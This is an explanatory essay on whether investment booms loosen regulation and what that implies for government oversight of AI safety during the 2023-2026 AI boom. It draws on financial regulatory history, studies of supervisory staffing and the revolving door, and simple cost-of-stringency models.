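# Does an investment boom weaken AI safety oversight, and what has countered it?

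## What would it mean for a boom to weaken oversight?

Procyclical regulation loosens while a market booms and tightens after it falls. Most of the evidence for it comes from finance, where Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, traced the pattern through nearly all of ten famous booms between the 1720s and the 2000s. From 2023 to 2026, companies and investors put money into artificial intelligence (AI) on a scale with few precedents. Over the same years, governments began to build oversight of AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from people misusing AI systems or from the systems acting against their developers' intentions. If booms tend to weaken oversight, this new oversight is at risk largely regardless of the merits of any particular rule.

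### Rules, enforcement and money

Oversight of an industry consists of rules, the work of checking and enforcing them, and the money and staff for that work. Together these determine stringency, meaning how much the rules, as enforced, constrain what firms do. Each part can weaken while the others stay the same. A legislature can repeal one rule while inspectors go on enforcing the rest, and an agency can stop bringing cases even though no rule has been repealed. A budget can also become too small without anyone cutting it, because the industry has outgrown it.

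Loosening oversight need not be a mistake, since some rules do more harm than good. Dagher counts a policy as procyclical if it helps credit and asset prices expand in the boom and restricts credit in the bust, whether or not the policy was efficient. The same neutrality makes sense for AI, so dropping a bad rule still counts as loosening.

All three parts of oversight weakened before the March 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and the failed bank's supervisor, reviewed its own conduct and faulted itself for lowering its standards after Congress passed a regulatory relief law and for adopting a less assertive approach to supervision. Gulf News reported from the review that between 2016 and 2022 the banking sector's assets grew 37 percent while the Fed's supervisory headcount fell 3 percent, which left about 41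 percent more assets per supervisor.

Almost all of that increase came from the growth of the banks. Had the Fed kept its headcount level, the load per supervisor would still have risen by 37 percent. So when the supervised activity grows, as it does quickly in a boom, a flat budget is in effect a cut. The arithmetic overstates the loss a little, because some work does not grow with the industry. A regulator writes a capital rule once, whether it covers fifty banks or five hundred, but the work of examining banks grows with their number, size and complexity.

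In Ireland in the 2000s, by contrast, staffing costs rose under a hands-off regulator, which shows why oversight shouldn't be judged by one number. Dagher plots the staffing costs of the Irish central bank, which housed a new financial regulator from 2003. After inflation, those costs rose throughout the housing boom, with a step up in 2004. On their own, they would have suggested that oversight was getting stronger. Over the same years, the government was advertising its "light-touch" approach to finance. *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of the Oireachtas inquiry into the banking crash, describes the regulator's approach as non-intrusive.

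The regulator also had broadly sufficient legal powers, except for handling a crisis, the official who ran Irish banking supervision from May 2006 told the Oireachtas (2015), the Irish parliament. But it brought no prudential case (one about a bank's soundness) against any bank or building society from 2003 to the end of 2008. The official said that senior people saw sanctions mainly as a tool of consumer protection and feared the market's reaction once the crisis had begun, and that the department lacked the staff to build cases. About 50 people supervised roughly 80 banks. When the official asked for more staff in May 2008, superiors in effect refused. Numbers rose only after the state had guaranteed the banks' debts, toward 140 approved posts in 2010.

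A witness in that position has an interest in blaming thin staffing and unsupportive superiors, so the explanations deserve some caution. The count of cases does not depend on anyone's explanation. It is also consistent with the rising payroll, which covered a whole central bank in which bank supervisors were one small department. The official said that resources and culture can be "lost in statistics".

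Some of the Irish failure was forbearance, a regulator's choice not to act on a breach or weakness it knows about. Dagher notes that officials knew of poor internal checks at Anglo Irish Bank and did little. The regulator also had the legal power to make bank directors state that their firms were meeting their obligations. The industry pushed back, the Department of Finance discussed the matter with the regulator, and the power was never used. By the same supervisor's account, though, the regulator was the only public body that tried to cool property lending. It took no enforcement action, but it tightened a rule slightly by choosing cautiously where new European capital rules gave it discretion.

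### How to measure each part

Economists have measured rules by scoring regulators' formal powers, adding up points for independence from the executive, powers to investigate and issue orders, and the range of criminal penalties. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, compared such scores for stock-market regulators with their own measure of resources, based on staff per million inhabitants and budget per billion dollars of national income. Formal powers and resources often did not match. France scored 0.77 on a leading index of formal powers, more than a standard deviation above the average, but its budget was about a third of the average. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. Even two well-known indices of formal powers had a correlation of only −0.11 with each other.

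Regulators' resources tracked the size of countries' stock markets better than their formal powers did. In Jackson and Roe's main set of regressions, staff or budget had a statistically significant link to market size in 14 of 16 appearances, and formal powers in 3 of 12. Strong enforcement may help markets grow, but a country where many people own shares may also demand a better-funded regulator. Jackson and Roe think both happen. The second effect is a reason to expect a boom to raise budgets. Their comparison is between countries at one time, so it cannot show what happens to a single regulator as prices climb.

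Money and staff are also flawed measures of oversight. Jackson and Roe point out that an agency can spend its budget badly or fill its posts with cronies, and that the United States and the United Kingdom have used similar resources quite differently, with American regulators imposing far more public sanctions. Dagher adds two problems that bear directly on booms. Governments reorganize their regulators, especially after crises, which breaks the data series. Much agency work also consists of processing company filings, which rises and falls with the market and doesn't measure how closely supervisors are looking.

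The remaining measure is enforcement output, meaning cases and fines. It looks like the most direct measure but is the hardest to interpret, because a regulator that brings few cases may be lax or may be so well equipped that firms rarely break its rules. Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, studied the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, from just after the Second World War to 2010. Larger budgets made the SEC more active and improved firms' compliance. More activity raises the number of cases and better compliance lowers it, so the total alone is ambiguous. In a boom, more companies sell more shares to more people, so a steady number of cases may amount to a decline relative to the size of the market.

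How agencies count their cases also matters. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, examined ten years of changes in how the SEC reported its enforcement statistics. It recommended that the SEC document its procedures for compiling and verifying the statistics, and the SEC agreed.

Dated decisions, such as a repealed rule, a dropped investigation or a refused request for staff, are better evidence of weakened oversight than any index. But someone has to choose which decisions to list, and a historian who expects loosening will find it more easily than one who does not. Numbers are most useful for checking such a list, provided they are adjusted for the size of the activity being supervised.

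### The AI investment boom

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the most capable AI models. It is a Commerce Department office that depends on Congress for its budget each year. Some states have also passed AI safety laws. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot make rules for their developers.

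The activity under oversight has grown very fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centers, chips and other capital projects in 2025 and were on course for $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) estimates that the 2026 spending of those four and Oracle is a larger share of the US economy than the Apollo program, the interstate highways or the broadband build-out took at their peaks. Only the Louisiana Purchase, and perhaps the railroads, took more. Not all of this spending is for AI. A Goldman Sachs estimate cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) puts AI-related capital spending alone at about $765 billion across the industry in 2026.

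By late October 2026, the same five companies had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). Much of the money is borrowed. In *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, Minevich (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $570 billion in new AI-related debt for 2026, more than double the previous year's amount.

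The growth affects an oversight office as it did the Fed's bank supervisors. An office whose budget stayed level from 2025 to 2026 would have had about 43 percent less money per dollar of the four companies' capital spending. This measure is crude because testing a model costs much the same whatever its developer paid for the data center. The number of new models, what they can do and how many people use them are better measures of the work to be done.

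Share prices fell in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more than 30 percent of its value, nearly $2 trillion, between its record on October 6 and mid-November, as Minevich wrote in an opinion column for *Fortune*. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5 to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. It stood at 24,187 after another drop on December 4, as Xinhua (December 2026) reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*. Lenders grew wary too, and in October the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, passed 16 percent, a level that usually signals distress. Chang (2026), in *AI boom raises financial crisis fears among US regulators*, reported that US regulators had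 warned that markets and the wider economy could suffer a shock if AI growth fell short of expectations. The regulators were concerned with financial stability. Oversight of AI safety is separate, and one kind of oversight can strengthen while the other weakens.

An asset boom is a rapid rise in the prices of one class of assets and in the investment that goes into it. It is a bubble only if the prices prove unjustified, which is not settled for AI. Wang and Chen define the bubble as an asset's price minus its fundamental value, meaning what its future earnings are worth today. Measuring it requires forecasting earnings many years ahead, and reasonable analysts disagree on those forecasts. Ramzanali reports that J.P. Morgan's analysts expect $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years and think the industry would need $650 billion in yearly revenue to justify it, while OpenAI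 and Anthropic, two leading developers, took in $13 billion and $4 billion in 2025. However, Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data-center products in a single quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. In May 2026, before the sell-off, Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it, such as thinly profitable application companies and speculative data centers.

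Calling the boom a bubble makes little difference to oversight. A legislator deciding in 2025 whether to fund a testing office faced that year's spending and optimism and the companies' new wealth. Whether the prices were justified would become clear too late to influence the vote.

### What "predictably" demands

A boom predictably weakens oversight only if oversight loosens in most booms, including those that don't end in a crash. Most histories cannot show this because they start from crashes. Dagher took his cases largely from a standard list of the greatest financial bubbles, and all of them ended in a crisis. Lax oversight may help turn a boom into a crash. If so, a list of crashes will include too many lax regulators and omit booms that deflated gently under firm ones. Some booms do end without a crash, since the research that Wang and Chen review finds that a sharp run-up in an industry's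 share prices makes a crash more likely but not certain. The evidence must also include periods without a boom, because booms don't predict looser rules if rules loosen just as often without them.

The loosening must also have a cause other than a change of government. A party that wins office promising lighter regulation will probably deliver it whatever share prices are doing, and the boom then wrongly gets the credit. This is a serious problem for the AI boom, because a new US administration took office in the middle of it, in January 2025. Loosening would be better evidence if it happened without a change of government, or at about the same time in countries whose governments had little else in common. A policy that outlasts a change of ruling party would also count, such as the official support for Spain's housing boom, which continued under both main parties.

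This condition is probably a little too strict. Prosperity can help a deregulating party win an election, so a boom can weaken oversight that way, and a test that sets elections aside would not count that effect. Dropping the condition would be worse, since almost any policy shift between 2023 and 2026 could then be attributed to the boom.

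## Why might a boom loosen oversight?

A boom could loosen oversight in at least five ways. It can lower people's estimate of the risk, make restraint mean giving up more, tempt politicians to prove their expertise, give firms the means to lobby and to hire regulators away, and make governments more afraid of losing the industry to rivals. Each depends on a condition that may not hold. Real episodes usually mix several, but it helps to separate them because their expected effects differ when the public distrusts the booming industry, as it does with AI.

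### Beliefs about the risk

Dagher's "sentiment hypothesis" is the simplest explanation. Suppose that politicians know what voters and investors know, and that everyone grows more optimistic as the years pass without a crisis. Because rules on lending make banks lend less, an honest politician who now thinks a crisis unlikely will want fewer such rules, and so will the typical voter, without anyone being bribed or misled.

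A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Let r stand for stringency, c for the cost of each unit of it, p for the chance of a disaster and L for the loss if one happens. Assume that each extra unit of stringency cuts the expected loss by the same proportion, so that the expected loss is p·L·e^(−r). A policymaker who wants the lowest total cost then minimizes

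c·r + p·L·e^(−r).

The total is lowest where a little more stringency would cost as much as it saved, which happens at r = ln(pL/c). With L = 1,000, c = 10 and p = 10 percent, r is 2.30 and the expected loss is 10. If a run of good years lowers the policymaker's estimate of p to 2 percent, the chosen r falls to 0.69. If the true chance of disaster is still 10 percent, the expected loss rises from 10 to 50, while the rules cost about 16 less.

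If the risk had really dropped to 2 percent, the expected loss at the lower stringency would again have been 10, and loosening would have been correct. So optimism loosens the rules either way, but it does harm only if it is mistaken. It is hard to tell during a boom whether the optimism is mistaken, because most years would be quiet under either estimate.

US survey data fit the first half of this story. In the General Social Survey, which Dagher uses, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks peaked near the height of the dot-com boom and again at the height of the housing boom. It fell sharply after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and after 2008. People seem to lose confidence mainly in the industry that failed. The dot-com crash did lasting damage to confidence in large companies but only brief damage to confidence in banks, which had come through mostly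 unharmed.

The second half of the argument, that confidence in an industry leads to support for looser rules, has much less evidence. Dagher concedes that the data are thin. His best example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, which had more than 60 percent approval when confidence in banks was at its lowest. The next most popular bill of the time had little more than 40 percent. This is evidence about voters after a crash, but it doesn't show that voters asked for weaker rules before one.

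Rules may loosen even if voters don't ask for it. Dagher also describes a "news effect", in which people inform themselves about financial rules only after a crisis. As their interest fades, the rules decay and organized industries gain influence over the regulators. This can happen without anyone becoming optimistic.

Regulators' own beliefs may also matter. *Ideas Learning and Reputation* (2022) compares reform in two parts of US finance, which share the same electoral system and national model of capitalism. It attributes most of the swings in regulation to what regulators believe about the financial system and the purpose of rules. Threats to an agency's reputation from politicians, the industry or civil society groups then shape which reforms are possible. If this is right, regulators can become less cautious even while the public stays nervous.

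The beliefs explanation fails where people remain worried and attentive, or where officials judge risk by something other than the recent record. It also fails if the possible loss grows as fast as confidence. The formula depends only on the ratio pL/c, so a fivefold rise in the possible loss would cancel the fall in p from 10 to 2 percent and leave r at 2.30.

### The price of restraint

A policymaker can loosen oversight without changing their mind about the danger. If p stays at 10 percent and c doubles from 10 to 20, the chosen r drops from 2.30 to 1.61 and the expected loss doubles to 20. A boom can raise c because each rule that slows the industry then means forgoing more investment, jobs and tax revenue.

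Spain came close to this case. Construction's share of the economy rose by 4 percentage points in the ten years to 2008, reaching 10.7 percent. In 2004 advisers urged the prime minister to cut the tax incentives for buying homes. He resisted for political reasons, according to an account Dagher cites, and the government withdrew the incentives only after the bubble burst.

Governments that count on AI for growth are in a similar position. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes US Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His argument is about c, and someone could accept it without believing that AI is safe.

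Some of this loosening would be reasonable, because a society that gives up more by restraining an industry should accept a little more risk. But politicians also have a reason to loosen too much, because the tax revenue arrives this year and a disaster may not happen until a successor is in office. A politician who counts only half of the possible loss will choose an r that is 0.69 lower than one who counts all of it, whatever the other numbers are.

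This explanation works only if the cost of restraint grows faster than the danger. If a boom doubles both c and L, the formula gives 2.30 again. A banking system that has doubled in size can lose about twice as much, and AI systems with more users and more abilities can presumably do more damage. A policymaker who weighed both the cost and the danger might not loosen oversight.

It also depends on oversight being expensive, and oversight often costs less than firms claim. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compared top-ranked US banks, which receive more attention from supervisors, with otherwise similar banks. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, and their growth and profits were no lower. If that carried over to other industries, c would be low for much oversight even in a boom.

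Research on this question for AI is so far mostly theoretical. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Accidents such as toxic output or bad legal advice cost those firms money, so all parties have some reason to invest in safety. A legal minimum raises that investment further, but a strict one also cuts profits, which might slow adoption or push the provider out of the market. This gives some support to politicians who worry about the cost of strict rules, but not of rules in general. In the same model, competition generally leads the firms that build products to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, so competition need not make firms careless. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which are a central concern of AI safety oversight.

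Some rules also cost much more than others. Requiring a developer to test a model before release takes some staff and some weeks, while a limit on new data centers would directly reduce investment. A government concerned mainly with the economic cost of its rules should therefore relax limits on data centers first, and might leave testing requirements alone.

### Proving one's competence

Elections can make politicians loosen rules further than they themselves think wise. *Regulatory Cycles: A Political Economy Model* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) shows how this happens, using banks as an example.

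Banks in the model put a share of their assets into a risky investment, and the politician in office sets the maximum share. Bank owners cannot lose more than the capital they put in, so they always invest up to the maximum. The best limit is the share at which a bad year would just use up the banks' capital. It equals capital, as a share of assets, divided by the fraction that the risky investment can lose. For example, if capital is 10 percent of assets and the risky investment can lose 20 percent, the best limit is 50 percent of assets. If the investment can lose 50 percent, the best limit is 20 percent.

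Voters have only a general feeling about whether the possible loss is the small or the large one. Competent politicians find out which it is, and incompetent ones know no more than the voters. Voters see the limit a politician sets but not what the politician knows, and they are more likely to re-elect someone they think is competent.

When voters are optimistic during a boom and the risk really is low, an incompetent politician follows the public mood and sets the limit at 50 percent. A competent politician knows that 50 percent is right, but choosing it would make them look no different from an incompetent one, so they go further, perhaps to 60 percent. An incompetent politician would not risk this, because they don't know whether the possible loss is the large one, in which case a limit of 60 percent would be ruinous. Voters conclude that only someone with real knowledge would go that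 far, so the competent politician wins votes by deregulating past the point they know is best.

The reverse happens after a crash, when voters are gloomy, the risk is high, and competent politicians tighten regulation more than they should. Politicians overshoot most in both directions when the public mood is most extreme, so the theory can explain why big swings in regulation come with great booms and busts but not with every recession.

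In this model, if voters are optimistic and the risk is high without their knowing it, competent politicians tighten the limit. Tightening is the right policy, and it also distinguishes them from incompetent colleagues, who would see it as a needless cost. When the optimism is strong enough, competent politicians choose exactly the right limit. So in the most harmful kind of boom, only politicians who share the public's ignorance loosen the limit, and the motive to signal competence counteracts the loosening.

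That is hard to reconcile with the case of Brooksley Born, who headed the US agency that oversees derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset. She proposed regulating the derivatives that banks traded privately. The administration moved to shield that market from her agency, and she resigned. Born was an appointed official, not a candidate, so her case falls outside the model's assumptions, but it does suggest that warning against a boom earns less credit in practice than in the theory.

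The theory depends on three assumptions. Politicians must differ in what they know, because otherwise none could show voters that they know more than the others. They must want re-election, because otherwise they would set the best limit. They must also care about the consequences, because an incompetent politician who wanted only to win would copy any policy a competent one chose, however reckless, and voters could learn nothing from it.

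The effect of political polarization is less clear than Almasi, Dagher and Prato suggest. They argue that it makes the problem worse, because competent politicians can stand out only if there is some polarization. But in their formula for the overshoot, more polarization makes the overshoot smaller. Voters who choose by party give less weight to competence, so politicians gain less by proving they are competent.

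Nobody has tested the model directly. Its authors point out that it fits the Nordic countries, where corruption is low and regulation did not swing much during their boom and bust, but they already knew about this exception when they wrote the model. Low corruption could also have protected supervision there for simpler reasons.

### Money and staff

A boom also enriches the regulated firms, which can then spend more on lobbying and political campaigns, as mortgage lenders did before 2008. The politicians who oversee these firms may also have invested in the boom. Dagher notes that members of the British Parliament were heavily invested in the boom companies of 1720 and 1825.

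Dagher is nevertheless cautious about lobbying as an explanation. Bankers always want influence, most of all when governments are tightening the rules, so lobbying alone makes it hard to explain why rules become stricter after a crash. He suggests that politicians may choose to move closer to bankers in a boom and keep their distance afterward. On this view, lobbying works when politicians are already willing, and a boom makes them willing as well as providing the money for lobbying.

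Firms can also hire the regulators. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models workers who choose between the two jobs. In its numerical example, high-skill workers succeed at either job two times in three, and low-skill workers one time in three. A successful banking project earns 300, so banks pay the two groups 200 and 100 on average. The satisfaction of working as a regulator is worth 50 more than a banker's expected gain from misconduct, so the regulatory agency can attract the same people for 150 and 50. High-skill staff cost the agency three times as much as low-skill staff but get only twice as much done, so it hires low-skill staff first.

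If a boom raises the value of a banking project from 300 to 450 and nothing else changes, banks will pay high-skill workers 300 and low-skill workers 150, and the agency must offer 250 and 100. A low-skill regulator now costs twice as much, so the same budget hires half as many. Any high-skill regulators leave first. Bond and Glode show in general that when banking becomes more profitable, the best regulators leave, the chance of catching misconduct falls, and misconduct rises. This process can reinforce itself, because weaker policing makes a banking career more attractive and raises the salaries the agency has to compete with.

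The argument depends on the agency's budget staying fixed. A legislature could offset the loss by raising the budget as the industry's pay rises. The sorting also depends on people valuing the regulator's job more than the chance to cheat as a banker. Otherwise, the more skilled people become regulators, and Bond and Glode think a similar pattern may hold for police officers and criminals.

Regulators may lose more staff in a boom. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 35,000 online profiles to follow the careers, from 1988 to 2013, of people who had worked for US banking regulators. Net movement from the private sector into the regulators tended to fall when the economy grew faster, with a correlation of −0.6. Until 2007 this was mainly because staff quit the regulators more often in good years. Stays also became shorter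 over time, with 88 percent of those who started in 1988 remaining for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later.

The data show more regulators leaving during booms, but they don't show the extra loss of talented regulators that Bond and Glode predict. Highly educated regulators did have shorter careers in regulation, but their moves were no more sensitive to the economic cycle than anyone else's. The prediction could still be right, because education is only a rough measure of skill and the profiles cover only people who post them.

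Lucca and colleagues also tested the common suspicion that regulators go easy on banks in the hope of a job. If they did, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is harsh, but somewhat more left. This better fits the theory that firms pay for people who understand complicated rules, which gives regulators a reason to prefer such rules. The researchers call their test naive because it cannot detect favors in individual cases. Still, the result is a reason to think that the revolving door does harm mainly through lost staff and less through corrupted judgment.

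Losing staff greatly weakens oversight, at least when the loss is large. In the 1980s the office that supervised savings and loan associations (thrifts, which mostly made home loans) in one US region moved from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department left rather than move. Two field agents remained to cover almost 500 thrifts.

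These thrifts faced the same rules as thrifts elsewhere, so the episode is a rare natural experiment on supervision alone. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the unsupervised thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close the insolvent ones. A 2018 version of the study found no such pattern among lenders with a different supervisor, so the regional economy is an unlikely explanation. About two years after the move, the national board sent in 250 examiners and supervisors from other regions, and the extra risk-taking stopped, according to the 2017 version.

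A boom doesn't usually empty an office in this way. In the career data from before 2007, the share of regulators leaving for private jobs each year was only about 1.4 percentage points lower around recessions. Kandrac and Schlusche show that losing nearly all supervision has a large effect, but a gradual loss of staff could do much less. Gradual losses could also add up over a long boom, particularly if the industry grows at the same time.

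### Rivalry between governments

Governments compete for industries, and a boom makes winning them more valuable. In the formula, suppose a unit of stringency costs a country 10 if its rivals have similar rules, and 20 if it acts alone and firms can leave. Acting alone, each government picks a stringency of 1.61. If they all agreed to act together, each would pick 2.30. Each government's choice makes sense given what the others do, but they all end up with an expected loss of 20 instead of 10.

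If the damage would also spread across borders, governments have a second reason to do too little. If each government counts only the half of the loss that falls at home, the chosen r falls again, to 0.92. The example is crude, but it shows why agreements between countries matter most for risks that cross borders.

The rivalry in AI is about national power as well as business. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year halt to state AI laws said the United States would lose the race to China without it. Abiri calls the resulting policy of removing safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it fails even if national security is the only goal.

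Abiri disputes three assumptions. The first is that a lead gained by moving fast will last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty, relying largely on research into environmental regulation, which generally found small effects on competitiveness. The third is that racing makes a country safer. He thinks it spreads dangerous abilities to adversaries, including help with biological weapons, and in the long run produces systems that nobody can control.

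The evidence that the lead is short can support either keeping rules or loosening them. If rivals are only months behind, a country gains little by dropping its rules, but it could lose its lead by keeping a slow one. How much this matters depends on how long the rules delay companies, so the argument depends mostly on whether rules slow innovation. Evidence from environmental rules may not apply to AI, because a two-month delay matters little to a car maker but may matter a great deal to an AI company in a close race.

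Even if Abiri is entirely right that loosening oversight is unwise, governments may continue to do it. He argues that the policy survives because it suits companies, which prefer freedom, and politicians, who prefer simple stories. A belief about a race can therefore weaken oversight just as effectively when it is false.

Rivalry is also the explanation least tied to booms. The United States and China would compete over AI even if share prices were flat. Rivalry is an effect of the boom only to the extent that investment raises the stakes or lets firms credibly threaten to move. The explanation fails where governments coordinate their rules, or where a market is so large that firms would rather comply than leave it.

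### What follows for a boom that worries voters

In the financial booms that Dagher studied, the public mostly trusted the industry. In the AI boom, polls show more worry than enthusiasm. If public beliefs were the main cause of loosening, AI oversight should have held steady or grown since 2023, especially where politicians answer closely to voters on this issue. Oversight could still have weakened through the news effect, because people can tell a pollster that AI frightens them and still pay no attention to what a testing office does or how much money it has.

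Signalling gives a less clear forecast. Competent politicians should regulate AI more strictly than necessary if it is as dangerous as voters fear, but loosen the rules, and earn respect for doing so, if it is much safer. Nobody yet knows how dangerous AI is, so almost any policy would be consistent with the theory, which makes AI a weak test of it.

The other explanations do not depend on the public's mood. A government worried that restraint would hurt the economy would probably protect data center construction first and regulate most lightly where growth and tax revenue depend most on AI. Company money should have the most influence on matters that few voters follow, such as definitions, exemptions and budgets. Staff losses should be worst in offices with fixed salaries, because AI companies want the same few people who know how to test a model. Rivalry should affect states and cities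 less than national governments, and should lead national governments to block local rules as well as relax their own.

It would count against the public-beliefs explanation, and in favor of the others, if national governments loosened oversight despite voters' objections, mostly through budgets and technical details, while stricter rules survived in places less affected by the rivalry.

Falling share prices, like those in the autumn of 2026, offer another way to tell the causes apart. They should weaken the influence of company money and the pull of private salaries, but there is no obvious reason they would reduce fear of a foreign rival.

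## How regularly have financial booms loosened regulation?

In nine of the ten booms that Dagher studied, governments loosened financial rules or supervision before or during the rise in prices and tightened them after the crash. The cases span three centuries and seven countries. They are good evidence about booms that ended badly but weaker evidence about booms in general. Studies with other designs suggest that officials in a boom fail to tighten rules more often than they repeal them.

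### Ten booms that ended in crashes

Dagher took most of his cases from a list in a history by Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber. He left out a sovereign debt crisis, the Dutch tulip mania, which barely touched the wider economy, and the French Mississippi Bubble, which closely resembled England's South Sea Bubble. He split the list's single entry for the 2000s into separate cases for Ireland, Spain and the United States, and added the English crisis of 1825 to follow one country through two successive crises. His other cases are the US booms of the 1920s and 1990s and the booms that preceded the banking crises of the 1990s in Japan, Sweden and South Korea.

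He used historians' accounts of each episode to judge whether laws, subsidies and supervision had fed the boom and then restrained lending in the bust. He did not score the episodes on a common scale, so the count of nine out of ten is his judgment rather than a measurement.

Parliament tightened regulation during one English boom and loosened it during another. In June 1720 it passed the Bubble Act, which stopped anyone from forming a company that sold shares to investors without Parliament's approval. The South Sea Company, whose shares had risen from £120 in January to about £550, had bribed politicians and pushed for the law to stop newer companies from competing for investors' money. The crash came that summer anyway, and Parliament kept the Act for a century. In the boom of 1825, some legislators called for stricter enforcement, but members who had invested in the new companies resisted,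 and Parliament repealed the Act in June. A panic followed in the last months of the year, and by the end of 1826 close to a tenth of English banks had failed.

The Act's repeal fits Dagher's pattern closely, but its passage does not, because Parliament imposed a severe restriction at the height of a boom. Dagher classes the passage as forbearance because it was meant to prolong the rise in one favored company's shares. That is a fair reading, but someone judging only by the strictness of the rules would record a tightening.

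Supervision often weakened along with the rules, or without any change to them. In Florida in the 1920s, two developers used a senator's influence to get around federal limits on new banks and created 61 by 1925. Examiners who found weak banks there could not close them. In Japan, the finance ministry dissolved its division for regulating financial institutions in 1984, and its staff shrank as share and land prices soared. Its supervisors could inspect a bank only once every two or three years.

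Dagher also plots the staff and spending of US financial regulators from 1960 to 2013. Staff numbers jumped during the savings and loan crisis, then fell almost continuously, and by the height of the housing boom they were back at their mid-1980s level. Inflation-adjusted spending rose from the 1960s until the mid-1990s, then stayed flat until the late 2000s. Both staff and spending climbed after 2008. The SEC's budget also stalled in the late 1990s, while share prices rose sharply.

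The fall in staff is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the earlier jump was at the agency that insures bank deposits, which needed people to deal with failed banks and presumably needed fewer afterwards. The flat spending is better evidence because the markets were growing throughout. Dagher's figures for other countries have larger gaps. The South Korean series breaks in 1998, when a new agency took over much of the work. The Spanish series covers staff costs for the entire central bank, and Dagher cautions against attributing its sharp drop between 2004 and 2005 to the regulatory cycle.

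Dagher has statistical evidence for the tightening after a crash. The World Bank surveyed countries' bank regulation in 2001, 2003, 2007 and 2011, and Dagher compared about 100 countries' 2011 answers with their earlier ones. Governments that had spent more on rescuing banks had tightened more. Each additional 1 percent of national income spent on rescues went with a rise of 0.03 to 0.10 points in an index of capital rules, which set how much of their own money banks must put at risk, and of 0.23 to 0.26 points in an index of supervisors' powers. He concludes that the cost to taxpayers influenced the backlash.

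One result from the same regressions fits his account less well. They include a separate term for having had a banking crisis at all, which for capital rules is −2.9 points, though only weakly significant. Capital rules tightened by 0.10 points for each percent of national income that the rescue cost. By these estimates, a country with a crisis tightened its capital rules more than a similar country without one only if its rescue cost more than about 30 percent of national income, and few did. For supervisors' powers the threshold is about 7 percent. So expensive crises led to stricter rules, but crises in general may not have. The surveys include only one round after the crash, and the regressions do not test whether rules loosened in the boom.

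### Did the loosening follow the boom?

Studying only crashes could greatly distort Dagher's count. In a hypothetical set of 100 booms, governments loosen the rules in 50, and 27 of those crash, compared with 3 of the other 50. A historian who studied only the 30 crashes would find looser rules in 90 percent of them, although governments loosened the rules in only half of all the booms.

The list also leaves out long periods of growth without a crash. The main US financial laws of the 1930s stayed largely unchanged until the 1980s, through decades of rapid growth, and Dagher notes that the country had no financial crisis in that time. Those decades had no mania on the scale of the 1920s, so they are only a partial counterexample, but they do show that prosperity alone doesn't always weaken rules quickly.

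In several of Dagher's cases, the loosening came first and helped start the boom. South Korea's growth had slowed from 8 or 9 percent a year to just over 5 percent when a new president took office in 1993 and introduced a stimulus package that included looser financial rules. An investment boom followed from 1994 to 1996. This order is common. Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni (2021), in *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps*, cite earlier research in which financial liberalization preceded about 70 percent of banking crises. If loosening mainly causes booms rather than results from them, a boom that began for another reason, such as a new technology, may not weaken oversight.

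But booms and loosened regulation can influence each other in the same episode. Parliament repealed the Bubble Act three years into a boom, and Japan's ministry lost staff as prices rose. Loosening during a boom is better evidence that booms weaken oversight than loosening beforehand, but Dagher's summary does not separate the two.

Some of the loosening was sensible modernization. Dagher reports that economists broadly approve of the 1994 law that let US banks operate across state lines, because it allowed the banks to spread their risks. His definition of procyclical policy can include such reforms, so the nine procyclical cases out of ten were not necessarily all mistakes.

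Sweden fits the pattern least because its supervision, as far as anyone has found, did not weaken. The state had controlled interest rates and bank lending for decades, partly to finance cheap housing. Just before the boom, between 1982 and 1985, it removed limits on private bond issues, lending and interest rates. Credit then grew at an unprecedented rate, and the share index rose 118 percent from 1985 to 1988. Dagher found little sign that supervision deteriorated, that private interests dictated the reforms or that housing subsidies grew during the boom. He attributes much of the crash to a fixed exchange rate that the government could not sustain. After the crash, Sweden kept liberalizing its economy but tightened oversight of banks, and the government and opposition largely agreed on the response.

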